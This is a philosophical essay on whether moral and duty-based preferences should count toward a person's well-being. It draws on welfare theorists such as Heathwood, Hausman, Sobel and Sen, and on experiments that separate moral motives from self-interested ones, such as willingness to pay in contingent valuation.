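Justin Gosling had already drawn this distinction between two senses of "want" in 1969. His example is a man who longs for a country walk but goes to comfort a depressed acquaintance instead, and who truthfully says he didn't want to go at all. In Parfit's example, a woman planning a day with a friend uses both senses when she says she wants them to do whatever the friend wants, not what she herself wants.

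Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, applies the distinction to preferences in economics. In an example he takes from Hausman, Jill drinks water with dinner because she has promised her husband to stay sober. Fanciullo thinks it is true both that she preferred wine and that, because of her promise, she preferred water. Her *genuine* preference reflects only what attracts and repels her, while her *behavioural* preference reflects everything that moves her, including the promise. People always choose according to their behavioural preferences, by definition, whereas their welfare depends closely on their genuine preferences. He thinks that economists who infer people's welfare from their choices have confused the two.

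An extended ordering is a behavioural ordering in this sense. Ruth's weight of 8 for repaying the loan measures how strongly she is motivated to repay it, so under the attraction rule none of that weight counts towards her welfare.

The attraction rule gives the same answers as the non-moral rule in the table only because of how Ruth feels. If she loved the forest, the attraction rule would count it and the non-moral rule still wouldn't. The attraction rule can also exclude preferences that look purely self-interested. Heathwood describes a smoker who spends a month resisting constant cravings. Not smoking is what he most wants in the behavioural sense, but it holds no appeal for him, so the theory implies that he had a bad month, and he would agree. (Heathwood can still say that giving up was good for him in the long run, because cancer would frustrate many of his later desires.) Similarly,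 Lois looks at a dinosaur skeleton and realises that she would hate to be eaten by a dinosaur. She would pay more to avoid this than to get almost anything else. But she knows it won't happen and feels nothing about it, so it would be absurd to conclude that she has gained a great benefit from not being eaten.

### People who love doing their duty

Heathwood accepts that acting morally can be good for people who are attracted to doing what is right. If you would be delighted to see your friend eat the last slice, and would feel so guilty about taking it that it no longer appealed to you, giving it away may be best for you. He thinks this is the right result, and an advantage over rules that exclude every preference based on a person's ideals. His view also seems to explain the resentful taxpayer better than the inclusive account does, since she pays what she owes without finding it attractive.

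Fanciullo considers someone who genuinely prefers to suffer some harm in another person's place. On his view, she benefits from the *apparent* satisfaction of a genuine preference. Seeing the other person spared might increase her well-being by 5 units while the pain reduces it by 20, so she is better off in one respect but 15 units worse off overall. His view therefore allows that people can sacrifice their own good even when they are glad to do it.

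But the attraction rule filters out desires based on love less well than those based on duty. The father with the insurance policy presumably longed for his sons to go to college, and didn't just think he ought to send them. On Heathwood's rule, that longing still counts in full. Fanciullo can exclude it because the father is no longer alive, so the desire can't appear satisfied to him. For the same reason, he would exclude Ruth's wish for her son to thrive after her death. A drawback of Fanciullo's view is that a man who falsely believes he has a loving family benefits from this belief as much as he would if it were true. Fanciullo replies that such a man is still at least somewhat better off for believing it, and that the view needn't be the whole truth about well-being.

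Someone might also object that merely behavioural preferences sometimes matter to well-being. For example, if a being with no feelings plays chess to win, winning might seem to make its life go better. Heathwood thinks people who agree are probably imagining Spock from *Star Trek*, who does have feelings. A being that truly didn't mind losing wouldn't benefit from winning.

### What someone else would want for you

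Under the care rule, Ruth's good depends on what someone who cared for her would want for her sake, rather than on her own preferences. Darwall thought that a person can rationally want many things that do nothing for her own welfare, such as the survival of the planet or her children's happiness long after her death. The person who cares for Ruth can be Ruth herself, if she thinks about her life with the same kind of concern.

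Adler turned this idea into a way of comparing lives. He wanted to repair Harsanyi's extended preferences, in which a spectator asks which of two people she would rather be. These have the same problem with moral reasons as ordinary preferences. Suppose two people commit the same crime, and one goes to prison while the other escapes. A spectator who believes in punishment might prefer to be the prisoner, but that doesn't make the prisoner better off.

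Adler therefore replaces empathy with sympathy. Someone who empathises with a frightened child at the edge of a well imagines how the child feels, perhaps with indifference or even cruelty, whereas someone who sympathises wants the child to be safe for the child's sake. In Adler's version, a spectator ranks two possible outcomes for Ruth by asking which she prefers when she sympathises only with Ruth. The spectator has no reason to want the forest to survive for Ruth's sake, but she may well want Ruth's team to win, knowing how happy that would make Ruth.

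A sympathetic spectator may still disagree with Ruth about what is good for her. If Ruth prefers an indulgent life to a healthy one, and the spectator thinks she undervalues her health, the spectator will prefer the healthy life for her. Adler allows this, but for people who find it too paternalistic, he also offers a version in which the spectator's ranking of Ruth's possible lives has to match her own *self-interested* preferences. Ruth's judgment then decides what is good for her, but this version assumes that we can already tell which of her preferences are self-interested, which is what we wanted to use the rule to find out.

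Caring about someone may also involve wanting more for her than well-being. Barrett imagines a parent whose adult child is living happily in debauchery and villainy. The parent wants the child to be a good person, for the child's own sake, even if the child would be worse off. If this makes sense, a friend might want Ruth to keep her promise for Ruth's sake without thinking it would benefit her, so the table lists "unclear" for her promise and for killing.

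### What a better-informed self would want

Railton's rule leaves the judgement to a version of Ruth who knows everything relevant and makes no mistakes. This excludes preferences that depend on errors, but not moral preferences such as Ruth's concern for the forest, which isn't an error. In a passage that Sobel quotes, Railton allows that an ideally informed person might want to pursue other people's well-being as an end in itself. Sobel lists him among the philosophers who count only non-moral preferences. That restriction gives his theory the problem of group loyalties, but without it the theory still counts nearly everything in Ruth's extended ordering.

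Her team might be the exception. An informed Ruth who could see that the team would lose for the next twenty years might want her actual self to stop caring. That could be good advice, but it doesn't show that a win tomorrow would do her no good.

Fanciullo raises a different worry about measuring people's welfare by the preferences they would have if they were perfectly rational. People might differ so much from their ideal selves that getting what those selves want would leave them indifferent or even upset. Railton shared this concern to some extent. He thought that what is good for a person must be something she would find "in some degree compelling or attractive", at least if she were informed and rational. Heathwood takes this as support for his own theory, since Railton's words describe attraction rather than a mere disposition to act.

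### Stating a filter without knowing what well-being is

As Sobel notes, Griffin's criterion for the right preferences is openly circular. If well-being consists in satisfying certain preferences, choosing those preferences by whether they bear on well-being explains neither. Other rules avoid this circularity with varying success. Overvold's rule uses only logic and the person's reasons, but it gives the wrong answers about duty. The non-moral rule needs an account of what is moral, and the Success Theory needs an account of what a life is about, though neither account has to mention well-being.

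The care rule looks circular, since caring about someone seems to mean wanting things to go well for her. Adler concedes that his account is circular but argues that the circle isn't vicious, because he defines facts about well-being in terms of people's *judgements* about well-being, not in terms of those facts themselves. Similarly, philosophers can define red things as things that look red to normal observers. The definition uses the word "red" to define red things, but we can still use it to find out whether something is red.

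Barrett answers the charge of circularity differently. His theory counts what you want for your own sake, and he thinks that wanting something for someone's sake is a basic psychological fact, like the strength of a desire. Wanting something for someone's sake can't simply mean wanting what is good for her, or a parent's wish for an upright but less happy child would make no sense. If he is right, we can filter preferences without mentioning well-being. He admits that if someone wanted a stranger to recover for her own sake, not the stranger's, with nothing to explain why, his theory would oddly count the recovery as good for her. He replies that this desire would be pointless, like wanting to count blades of grass, and that pointless desires are a separate problem for every desire theory.

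Barrett's rule seems the best of these answers to the philosophical objection, and like Heathwood's, it needs only psychological facts. But both rules require facts that Ruth's ranking doesn't contain. Fanciullo admits it isn't clear how anyone could measure genuine preferences reliably. Choices don't reveal them, and people are often wrong about their own feelings. He suggests economists might instead measure people's opportunities to satisfy such preferences, through access to health, work, hobbies and social groups. That may be good policy, but it doesn't measure well-being from a preference ordering.

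Adler thinks nobody has yet found a successful filter that avoids evaluative judgements. If he is right, a measurer who relies on such judgements can still rank many lives, but loses some of what made preferences attractive. The ranking is no longer neutral, because the measurer has to use somebody's view of what makes a life go well. It is also incomplete. Adler's simplest way of combining spectators' views is the *Pooling Rule*, on which one life is at least as good as another only if every spectator ranks it at least as high. If one of Ruth's friends puts the healthy life first and another puts the indulgent life first, the rule implies that neither life is better for her and that they aren't equally good.

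Hausman suggests a more modest approach, which doesn't try to define well-being. As Fanciullo explains it, economists can judge when someone is choosing for her own benefit and knows enough to choose well by relying on platitudes, such as that adequate nutrition usually makes people better off. Her choices are then evidence of what is good for her. Such platitudes would settle the case of Ruth's health. They would help much less with her promise or her team, because the disagreement there is about whether getting what she wants is good for her at all.

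## Estimating well-being from choices with moral motives

We can learn something about what is good for Ruth from her choices about her health, even if nobody can define well-being. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, defend welfare economics on this basis. They deny that well-being consists in getting what one prefers, because people's preferences aren't always self-interested and false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them. But on their *evidential view*, people's preferences are reliable indicators of what is good for them when they are concerned with their own interests and judge them reasonably well.

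On this view, a preference is evidence of well-being rather than well-being itself, just as a thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature. The reading is good evidence unless something else, such as direct sunlight, is heating the bulb.

Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, lists three assumptions behind the view: people have true beliefs about their options, they are competent judges of what is good for them, and they choose for their own benefit. If a woman knows that her drink contains arsenic, knows that dying would be bad for her and is choosing for her own good, she won't drink it. She might drink it if she doesn't know what arsenic is. She might also drink it knowingly if her death is the only way to convince the authorities that there is arsenic in the water supply of millions of people. In that case, her choice would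 be no evidence that dying was good for her.

Moral reasons violate the third assumption. In *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, Hausman (2012) argues that when preferences aren't good evidence of welfare, there is little reason to satisfy them. So he can say that Ana's preference for the forest is almost no evidence of how well her life would go. Someone who accepts the evidential view therefore can't use the whole of an extended ordering to measure well-being, only the comparisons in which the moral reasons are the same on both sides. If Mara chooses between two jobs and could take either without breaking a promise, her choice is fairly good evidence of which job is better for her.

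### Objections to the evidential view

Sarch (2015) objects that Hausman and McPherson haven't yet shown that self-interested preferences are reliable enough evidence of well-being, or at least the best we have. How reliable they are depends partly on what "self-interested" means. It could mean that a preference is about one's own life, or that a person forms it by asking what would be good for her. Ruth's wish to repay her loan is self-interested in the first sense because it is about her own conduct, but it isn't evidence that repaying benefits her. The second sense correctly excludes this wish. But a preference that is self-interested in the second sense reflects Ruth's opinion about her own good, and we still need a reason to trust that opinion.

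Hausman proposes checking the three assumptions against platitudes about what is good for people. Hersch notes that if a platitude already settles what is good for people, nobody needs to study their choices. He suggests a more charitable reading, in which platitudes show the kinds of situation where people choose well for themselves. Economists can then trust people's choices in similar situations that no platitude covers, such as choosing between cotton and polyester school uniforms. People's motives must be similar too. Parents who want a comfortable uniform are probably choosing for their child's benefit, but parents who boycott a manufacturer because it employs children may not be.

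Hersch's main objection is that the same reasoning supports other measures equally well. It is also a platitude that people can usually tell how their lives are going, so surveys of life satisfaction are evidence of well-being too. When surveys and choices disagree, the evidential view gives no reason to trust one over the other. Hersch cites a study of colonoscopies in which patients' preferences between procedures had almost no correlation with how long the procedures lasted (0.03), but a much stronger one (0.67) with the average of the worst pain and the pain in the last three minutes. Patients would therefore prefer a longer procedure with more total pain if it ended gently, while a measurer who adds up the pain from moment to moment would recommend the shorter one.

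Hersch thinks policy-makers must then commit to a theory of well-being, choose a measure for practical reasons such as convenience, or stop trying to promote well-being. This seems right about the colonoscopies, where the patients were thinking only of themselves, but moral motives pose less of a problem. Hersch allows that if platitudes show that the assumptions behind one measure fail, policy-makers should instead use another whose assumptions hold. If Ruth says she is repaying the loan only because she ought to, we have a reason to rely on her report of how her life is going rather than on her choice.

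Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, thinks economists need not fall back on treating preferences as evidence of well-being. He distinguishes three theories, on which well-being consists in satisfying people's actual preferences, their informed preferences, or the ideal preferences they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. He defends the informed-preference theory. Informed preferences are those a person can form from accurate information and careful judgement, and they may be somewhat incomplete or inconsistent.

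Fumagalli argues, against critics, that economists can often reconstruct such preferences from people's muddled choices, at least roughly. On one method, by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choices vary with irrelevant features of the situation, it is indeterminate which option is better, unless some choices were demonstrable mistakes. Similarly, if the amount she would pay for something depends on how it is described, economists can report a range instead of a single amount.

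He also responds to the worry that some informed preferences seem to have nothing to do with a person's own life. He thinks that most informed preferences aren't like this, that these cases are hard because well-being is a complicated notion, and that other theories have hard cases too. He argues that we can hardly tell whether the evidential view's conditions hold without a theory of well-being, and that the view gives little guidance when they don't.

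Both criticisms of the evidential view have some force. But Fumagalli's own theory gives little help to someone measuring Ruth's well-being, because its conditions concern information and consistency, and her preference for repaying the loan is both informed and consistent. He argues that satisfying informed preferences tends to be better for people than satisfying uninformed ones, but this could be true even if repaying the loan makes Ruth worse off. The evidential view at least gives the measurer a reason to doubt that her choice is good evidence of her well-being.

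### How often people choose what they expect to make them happier

The evidential view would be little use if people rarely chose for their own benefit. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) tested something close to this in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* They described pairs of options to a convenience sample of 1,066 adults, a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, and 633 students. One pair was a job paying $80,000 a year that allowed about 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 with unusual hours and less sleep. Respondents said which option they thought they would choose, and which would give them greater happiness or life satisfaction.

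The two answers matched 83 percent of the time on average, but the rate ranged from below 50 percent to above 95 percent depending on the scenario, the group and the wording. The mismatches were systematic. Respondents' predictions about their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status helped explain their choices even after Benjamin and colleagues accounted for predicted happiness.

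This is encouraging for anyone who uses choices to measure welfare, but it doesn't mean that 17 percent of choices are moral. Someone who takes a job for its status isn't acting from duty, and someone who takes it for a sense of purpose may be choosing what is best for her, if there is more to well-being than happiness. The choices were also hypothetical, and people can be wrong about what will make them happy. Most of the scenarios were about things like jobs and housing, so the match could be much worse for choices about promises or rain forests.

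A later study by the same group, *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2014), directly measured how much people care about being moral. About 4,600 Americans chose between pairs of options that differed in several aspects of life. For example, one option might offer slightly better health but slightly less freedom than the other. The researchers used these choices to estimate each aspect's relative *marginal utility*, which is how much a small improvement in it adds to an option's appeal. Family, health, security, values, freedom, happiness and life satisfaction all had high marginal utilities. Being a good, moral person who lives by their own values ranked near the top.

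Benjamin and colleagues propose using these estimates as weights in an index of well-being. Suppose, with invented numbers, that being moral has a weight of 0.5 and health a weight of 0.4. If a nurse volunteers in an epidemic, and her moral score rises by one point while her health score falls by one, the index records a gain of 0.1. Perhaps she is better off, since people may be right that integrity is part of a good life. But she would have made the same choices in the survey if she thought of morality as a demand on her rather than a benefit to her. The study shows that people care a lot about being moral, but not whether they care about it for their own sake.

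### Detecting duty by changing the odds

The economists Daniel Chen and Martin Schonger found a way to detect one kind of moral motive from choices alone. A participant decides how much money to give away, knowing that the decision will take effect only with a certain probability. If it doesn't take effect, nobody will see it. Chen and Schonger vary the probability.

Suppose Ruth can keep €10 or give it to a charity. She assigns a weight of 10 to keeping the money and 6 to the charity having it. Her decision takes effect with probability p, and what happens otherwise is the same whichever she chooses. If she cares only about outcomes, she compares 10p with 6p, so she keeps the money whatever p is.

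Now suppose she also thinks she has a duty to decide generously, which carries a weight of 1 whether or not her decision takes effect. Giving then scores 6p + 1, so she gives if

6p + 1 > 10p, that is, if p < 0.25.

She keeps the money when her decision is certain to count, but chooses to give it away when the decision has only a 10 percent chance of counting. Choosing to give has a lower expected cost when the decision probably won't count, but it fulfils her duty just as well.

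In Chen and Schonger's experiments, the amounts people gave varied with the probability. This is evidence that some of them cared about the decision itself, if they otherwise chose as expected utility theory assumes. But someone who treats a 10 percent chance as smaller or larger than it is might also change her answer, for reasons unrelated to duty.

The method can detect something that Mara's gambles couldn't, because her penalty depended only on whether she broke her promise. But it doesn't rule out that doing her duty benefits Ruth. She might enjoy thinking of herself as generous, and pay for this pleasure only when it is cheap. The weight of 1 would then be part of her well-being. The method also misses duties about results, such as a duty to ensure the charity gets the money, because their weight shrinks with p just as the value of the money does.

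### Whether doing good makes people happier

Moral motives wouldn't distort the measurement if helping others made people happier by as much as they cared about helping. In 2008 the psychologists Elizabeth Dunn, Lara Aknin and Michael Norton gave 46 people either $5 or $20 in the morning to spend by the end of the afternoon. They told some to spend it on themselves, and others to spend it on someone else or give it to charity. Those who spent the money on others were happier that evening, and the amount they had received made no difference.

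Because 46 people is a small sample, Aknin, Dunn and colleagues published much larger replications in 2020, having registered their plans in advance. In the first experiment, 712 students bought something either for themselves or for a stranger in need, and those who bought for the stranger were happier immediately afterwards. In the second, 1,950 adults remembered spending money either on themselves or on someone else, and there was no detectable difference in happiness between the two groups. The researchers suspected that people hadn't paid enough attention to the task, so they changed it slightly and tried again with 5,199 people. Those who remembered spending on someone else were slightly happier.

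So spending on others probably makes people a little happier for a short time. But the researchers decided who would spend on whom, and the sums were small, so nobody had to give up much out of duty. The experiments don't show whether Ruth would be happier if she used her last $10,000 to repay a loan.

Armin Falk and Thomas Graeber studied a bigger sacrifice in 2020. Each participant either received €100 or triggered a €350 donation, which was expected to save one life. Participants chose between two lotteries with different chances of these outcomes. This let Falk and Graeber see what people wanted, and also compare the happiness of people who made the same choice but got different outcomes.

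Saving a life made people slightly happier at first. A month later, those who had received the money were happier, even among participants who had chosen the lottery with the better chance of saving a life. These participants preferred an outcome that left them less happy, and most of them would presumably choose it again.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the case of the father with the insurance policy. It is direct evidence that a person's moral preference can favor an option that makes them less happy. It doesn't prove that the donors were worse off overall, since an objective-list theorist could say that saving a life is a great good for the person who does it. But anyone who defends the inclusive account on the grounds that virtue brings happiness has to explain this result.

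Studies of moral character don't settle the matter either. *Moral identity in relation to emotional well-being* suggests that people who see morality as central to who they are may be happier partly because they help others more, and that they may also think better of themselves. But happier people may find it easier to be kind, and an average difference between people doesn't show how a particular act affected the person who performed it. Bortolotti and Jefferson (2016), in *Moral Preferences*, argue that acting morally need not involve self-sacrifice. That is surely true, but counting moral motives in full when measuring well-being requires the stronger claim that acting morally never involves self-sacrifice.

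### Paying for things people will never use

Governments often need to know what a wilderness or a species is worth to people who will never see it. Since nobody buys these things, economists ask people how much they would pay for them, a method called *contingent valuation*. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, researchers asked households across the United States, most of which would never visit that coast, what they would pay to prevent another such spill. The median answer was $31, which implied a total of about $2.8 billion.

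In 1992 Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch argued that such answers measure how much people would pay for the moral satisfaction of contributing, not the economic value of what they are paying for. They found that people offered about as much for a broad set of public services as for one small part of it. They also asked one group how much they would pay for various causes, and another group how much satisfaction they would get from contributing to each. The satisfaction ratings predicted quite well how the causes ranked by the amounts the first group would pay.

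Another survey asked three groups what they would pay to stop migratory birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. One group read that this would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and the third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. If people based their answers on the number of birds saved, we would expect the third group to offer much more than the first.

Moral satisfaction, unlike duty, benefits the person who feels it. But it may come from contributing rather than from the birds being saved. A donor could get the same satisfaction from giving to a different cause, and may get none if the government saves the birds with her taxes. So even if Kahneman and Knetsch are right that people would enjoy giving $80, it doesn't follow that a government programme to save the birds would benefit each of them by $80.

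The philosopher Mark Sagoff objects to making such estimates at all. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), he describes asking his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Few wanted to visit the valley as it was, and most would have gone to the resort, but almost all thought building it would be wrong. Sagoff concludes that people have preferences as consumers and convictions as citizens. He argues that asking how much someone would pay for a conviction is a category mistake, and that we should consider whether the conviction is true instead.

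He seems right that the students' opposition didn't measure their own benefit, since the resort would have given most of them more enjoyable weekends. But their convictions could still have affected how their lives went. Some of them might have been miserable about losing the valley.

In *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2017), Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein argue that people lose welfare when others violate values they care about deeply, for example by mistreating animals. Government agencies often leave these losses out of cost-benefit analyses because they are hard to quantify. Posner and Sunstein think agencies should include them, and that the best way to measure them is to ask what people would pay. They accept that people's distress isn't the main reason to protect animals, and that the law forbids agencies from counting some moral views.

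There is a good case for including the losses, but a weaker one for measuring them by willingness to pay. Suppose a man would pay $50 to stop a cruel practice on distant farms. Thinking about it upsets him, and he would pay $10 for a pill that removed the distress and changed nothing else. He would pay the other $40 for the animals' sake. An agency that records a loss of $50 counts both the welfare he loses and the money he would give up because he thinks the practice is wrong.

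### A project that passes or fails

Suppose a project to protect a remote lake costs 30 a head, and a survey finds that each person would pay 40. They would pay 15 of this for their own benefit, because they might visit the lake or because they like knowing it is there, and the other 25 out of duty. The project passes a cost-benefit test by 10 a head if the measurer counts the full 40, but fails by 15 a head if the measurer counts only the 15.

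The same answers from the same people produce both results. The first result shows that people want the lake protected enough to pay for it, and the second shows that paying would leave them worse off. Both can be true, just as the father with the insurance policy could want his sons' schooling more than anything and still be worse off for paying for it.

Some of the 25 may also be a benefit, since people could feel guilty if the lake were ruined or proud if it weren't. Let s be the share of the 25 that does them good in this way. Their benefit is then 15 + 25s, and they break even if

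15 + 25s = 30, that is, if s = 0.6.

| Share of the 25 that benefits the payer | Total benefit | Gain after the cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | −15 |
| 20 percent | 20 | −10 |
| 60 percent | 30 | 0 |
| All | 40 | +10 |

A measurer who doesn't know s can still say that the benefit is between 15 and 40, much as Fumagalli allows a range when people's answers depend on the wording of the question. If the project cost 10, it would pass whatever the share was. At a cost of 30, the measurer would need to find out whether people's feelings about the lake account for more than 60 percent of what they would pay out of duty. That seems a lot for a lake most of them will rarely think about, but further questions could help to settle it.

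(All this concerns the people who pay. If a village drinks from the lake, the villagers' benefit belongs in the total too, and the measurer has to avoid counting it again through the payers' concern for them.)

### Signs that a measure is picking up duty

If the amount a person will pay hardly changes with the size of the result, as with the birds, she may be paying for moral reasons rather than for her own benefit. Someone who pays for her own benefit normally pays more for more of it, at least until she has enough. This test isn't conclusive. People find it hard to imagine the difference between 20,000 birds and 200,000, so the amount may stay the same whatever their motive. A person may also have a duty that grows with the number of birds, in which case she may pay more for moral reasons.

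Another sign of a moral motive is that people would pay the same even if they never learned what happened. The measurer can ask what someone would pay to protect the lake if she would forget about it tomorrow and never hear of it again. Whatever she still offers can't be for visits, pride or peace of mind. If people can benefit without knowing it, as some theories allow, part of her offer might still be for her own good, but duty is the more likely explanation.

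It also helps to ask more than the one question surveys usually ask. Benjamin and colleagues asked people both what they would choose and what would make them happier, and a measurer can add a third question about which option would be better for them overall. If people would choose the lake but say that keeping the money would be better for them, then on the evidential view we should not use their choice to measure their well-being. Their answers could be wrong, for example because some people may be embarrassed to admit that they expect to benefit from being good.

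A refusal to name any price is also a sign of a moral motive. Someone who says that no amount of money would make her accept the destruction of a lake probably isn't describing an enormous benefit to herself. Replacing her answer with a very large number would make her appear to have more at stake than anyone who lives beside the lake.

It may be most useful to ask how the person would feel if the obligation disappeared. Suppose Mara's neighbour calls to say the hospital has moved the appointment, so Mara doesn't need to drive. If Mara is relieved and takes the job, keeping her promise would have left her worse off. If she is disappointed because she was looking forward to the drive, at least part of what looked like duty was something she wanted for herself.

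## Deciding what to promote on a person's behalf

Suppose a measurer asks these questions about the remote lake and gets honest answers. One woman would pay 15 to protect it for her own benefit and another 25 out of duty. A government that wants to act on her behalf still has to decide whether to count her stake as 15 or 40.

Most consequentialists would say 15, because they think well-being is what we should promote for people. Sobel suspects that much of this answer's appeal comes from assuming that a person's well-being and what matters to her always coincide.

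### Sobel's dilemma

A preference theory of well-being either counts everything a person cares about or leaves some of it out. Sobel thinks either choice creates a problem for consequentialists.

If all of the woman's preferences count toward her well-being, including her moral ones, she gains 40 when the government protects the lake. But counting them all makes self-sacrifice impossible, as Overvold argued, and a theory that tells people to promote everyone's well-being will sometimes require self-sacrifice.

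If preference theorists leave some of a person's preferences out of her well-being, she can sacrifice her own good, but her well-being no longer represents much of what she cares about, such as the forest in Ana's case. Defenders of this approach often say they don't impose values on anyone, since each person determines what is good for her. Sobel replies that they are still paternalistic, because they decide which of her concerns count.

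He thinks two ideas make it attractive to promote people's well-being. One is that we should make their lives go better, and the other is that we should let them decide what matters. For Ana, the first idea favours the promotion at work and the second favours the forest.

### Choosing what to put forward

Sobel follows the second idea. Under his *autonomy principle*, each person, once fully informed, chooses which of her concerns others should count, knowing how they will combine her answer with everyone else's. She doesn't choose how much weight her answer gets. Sobel says a principle that let people choose this too would obviously be false, since some people would accept nothing less than having everyone obey them.

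The principle depends on distinguishing two things people mean when they state a preference. When friends are choosing a film, one of them may say "I'd like us to see the western" because she thinks it would be the best choice for the group, all things considered. Or she may be voting for the western but happy to see whatever wins. Sobel calls the first a preference for an outcome and the second a preference as input.

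When Desdemona said that she and Iago should get equal shares of the cake, she was stating a preference for an outcome, and the measurer used it as input. If she had known how the measurer would use her answer, she would have asked for cake for herself and left fairness to the measurer. Both answers would have been honest, because she would have been answering a different question each time.

Sobel compares someone who ignores this distinction to a cheeky waiter. A diner orders a salad. The waiter asks what she would want if health didn't matter, and she says ice cream. He brings her ice cream and insists that he hasn't imposed anything on her, because she said she wanted it. Similarly, someone can ask Ana what she wants for her own sake, get a truthful answer, and still be wrong to treat it as her instructions.

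In another of Sobel's examples, a woman lives alone on a desert island and nothing she does affects anyone else. Suppose she would rather spend her years on a project that matters to her than on whatever would make her life go best. A consequentialist who wants to maximise well-being has to say that choosing the project is morally wrong, because hers is the only well-being at stake. The autonomy principle permits it. The consequentialist could reply that people have a weaker duty to promote their own good than to promote other people's, but this would give up the equal treatment of oneself and others that consequentialists usually insist on.

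The island example gives us a good reason not to forbid her project, but a weaker reason to help with it. We can think she is permitted to neglect her own good without thinking that a passing ship should bring her more materials instead of medicine.

Baron (1996), in *Norm-endorsement utilitarianism and the nature of utility*, develops a related idea by asking which moral norms people would endorse if they had no prior moral commitments. He argues that they would endorse norms that help satisfy all their nonmoral goals. Utility then consists of the goals people would want satisfied. Ana's concern for the forest would apparently not count if it is a moral commitment, whereas Sobel would let her put it forward.

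### Why the result isn't a measure of well-being

Sobel rejects using the autonomy principle as a filter in a measure of well-being, so that a person's well-being consists of whatever she puts forward. This would make her good depend on her opinions about what other people owe her. Two amateur pianists might love playing equally, while one thinks others should support her playing and the other thinks it is nobody else's business. Only the first would put her playing forward, but it would be strange if only she were better off for playing well.

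A climber who wants to reach a summit unaided won't ask others to promote this goal, but her life may go much better if she gets there. The principle also allows Ana to put forward the forest, which may not benefit her. What people put forward can therefore omit things that benefit them and include things that don't, so it may not measure their well-being.

### Strategic answers

People who know how others will use their answers may also misrepresent what they want. In the earlier model, where A and B share 10 units and B cares half as much about A as about B, counting all of B's concerns left B with 4 units. If B reports only the wish for a larger share, each gets 5, so B gains one unit by leaving out the concern for A.

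But B can do better than 5 by pretending to resent A. The resentful B in that model got 6.67 units, the same share that the sympathetic B would have kept if given the choice.

Sobel suggests letting people withhold any of their concerns but not claim concerns they don't have. He would also count only things people want for their own sake, not things they ask for to influence the result. B could then leave out the sympathy but couldn't invent the resentment. Sobel doesn't claim this solves the whole problem, and under his principle people get only as much control as is compatible with avoiding strategic answers.

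That may not be much. Suppose everyone on a street wants a street light more than anything else. Each expects the others to ask for it, so each puts forward a private wish instead, and nobody builds the light. They have all told the truth about what they want, but left out part of it. Enforcing Sobel's restriction would also require knowing which concerns people really have and whether they have them for their own sake, which choices did not show about Mara and Ruth.

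### The monument and the idealist

Sen distinguishes a person's well-being from her *agency*, her success in pursuing all her considered goals. In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), which Sobel quotes, he asks whether other people need to know only about her agency, since she might be the best judge of how others should view her. He thinks they need to know about her well-being too, for two reasons.

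Society may have a special responsibility to make sure that nobody starves or goes without treatment for a serious but easily treatable illness. It doesn't follow that society must give the same protection to someone's goal of putting up a statue to a hero. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, describes a similar case, a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon denies that this gives the man as strong a claim to help with the monument as he would have to help with getting enough to eat. He allows that the man may have some claim, since the monument matters to him so much, but thinks it weighs less than a claim based on an urgent interest, even if the man gives the two equal weight.

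Scanlon concludes that we compare people's claims by an objective standard, not by their preferences alone, though he finds the reasons for doing so inconclusive and possibly circular.

Bruenig (2013), in *TM Scanlon is wrong about in-kind benefits and you might be too*, objects to using this argument to give poor people goods instead of cash. He holds that a cash transfer is income a person is owed, like a wage, so if monuments are a bad use of income, the government should ban everyone from spending money on them, not only people who receive transfers. His objection largely doesn't affect Scanlon's claim about strangers' duties to help, but it shows that we need a separate argument to control what people do with money that is already theirs.

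Sobel's reply to Scanlon uses a similar distinction, between how large a share of society's resources the man should get and how he should be able to use it. If shares depended on how much people wanted things, those with expensive tastes would get more, which seems unfair to everyone else. But once the man's share is fixed, spending it on a monument takes nothing more from others. So his devotion may be a good reason to let him decide how to use his share, even if it is a poor reason to give him a larger one.

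Sobel also argues that the monument example doesn't support promoting well-being, because many things that make people's lives go better aren't urgent either. Thomas Nagel held that anyone has a reason to want your headache to stop, but not everyone has a reason to want you to climb Kilimanjaro, however badly you want to. The climb may do more for your well-being than enough food would, but society has less obligation to help with it. Anyone who rejects the autonomy principle on grounds of urgency should focus on basic needs, which are narrower than well-being. Sobel places well-being in "an unhappy middle position" between what people care about and what they urgently need.

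Sen's other reason is harder to answer. An idealist might be ready to give up his well-being completely for a cause. It would be monstrous for others to conclude that they can ignore what happens to him as long as the cause isn't harmed. But if he gives weight only to the cause, the autonomy principle seems to imply that hurting him harms nothing that counts.

Sobel accepts that this is a powerful objection. He responds that perhaps people's basic needs always make demands on others, and people choose what counts only above the level of those needs. He thinks this addresses what is disturbing about the case. If the idealist puts his weight on saving a rain forest instead of getting great coffee, it seems fine for others to give no weight to his coffee, even though it would make his life go better.

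Some cases are harder than the coffee example. Suppose the idealist faces ten years of loneliness, which others could easily prevent. If basic needs are limited to things like food and medical care, loneliness may not threaten any of them, but ignoring it would still be callous. Sobel could add company to the list, but if he keeps extending it whenever neglecting something seems wrong, his floor of basic needs will start to look a lot like well-being.

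(Some people fail to mention their own needs because others have taught them that they don't matter, for instance women whose culture treats them as born to look after everyone else. Sobel thinks that such preferences aren't fully autonomous, so a defender of his principle has another reason not to take them at face value.)

### Giving people what they would want

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to help others impartially and must choose between sending him on a luxury cruise and giving humanity a 5 percent higher chance of one day creating a utopia, which he will never see. Carlsmith wants the utopia, and says he would be extremely angry if someone chose the cruise for his sake. But on any theory of welfare that doesn't count all of his preferences, the cruise could easily be better for him.

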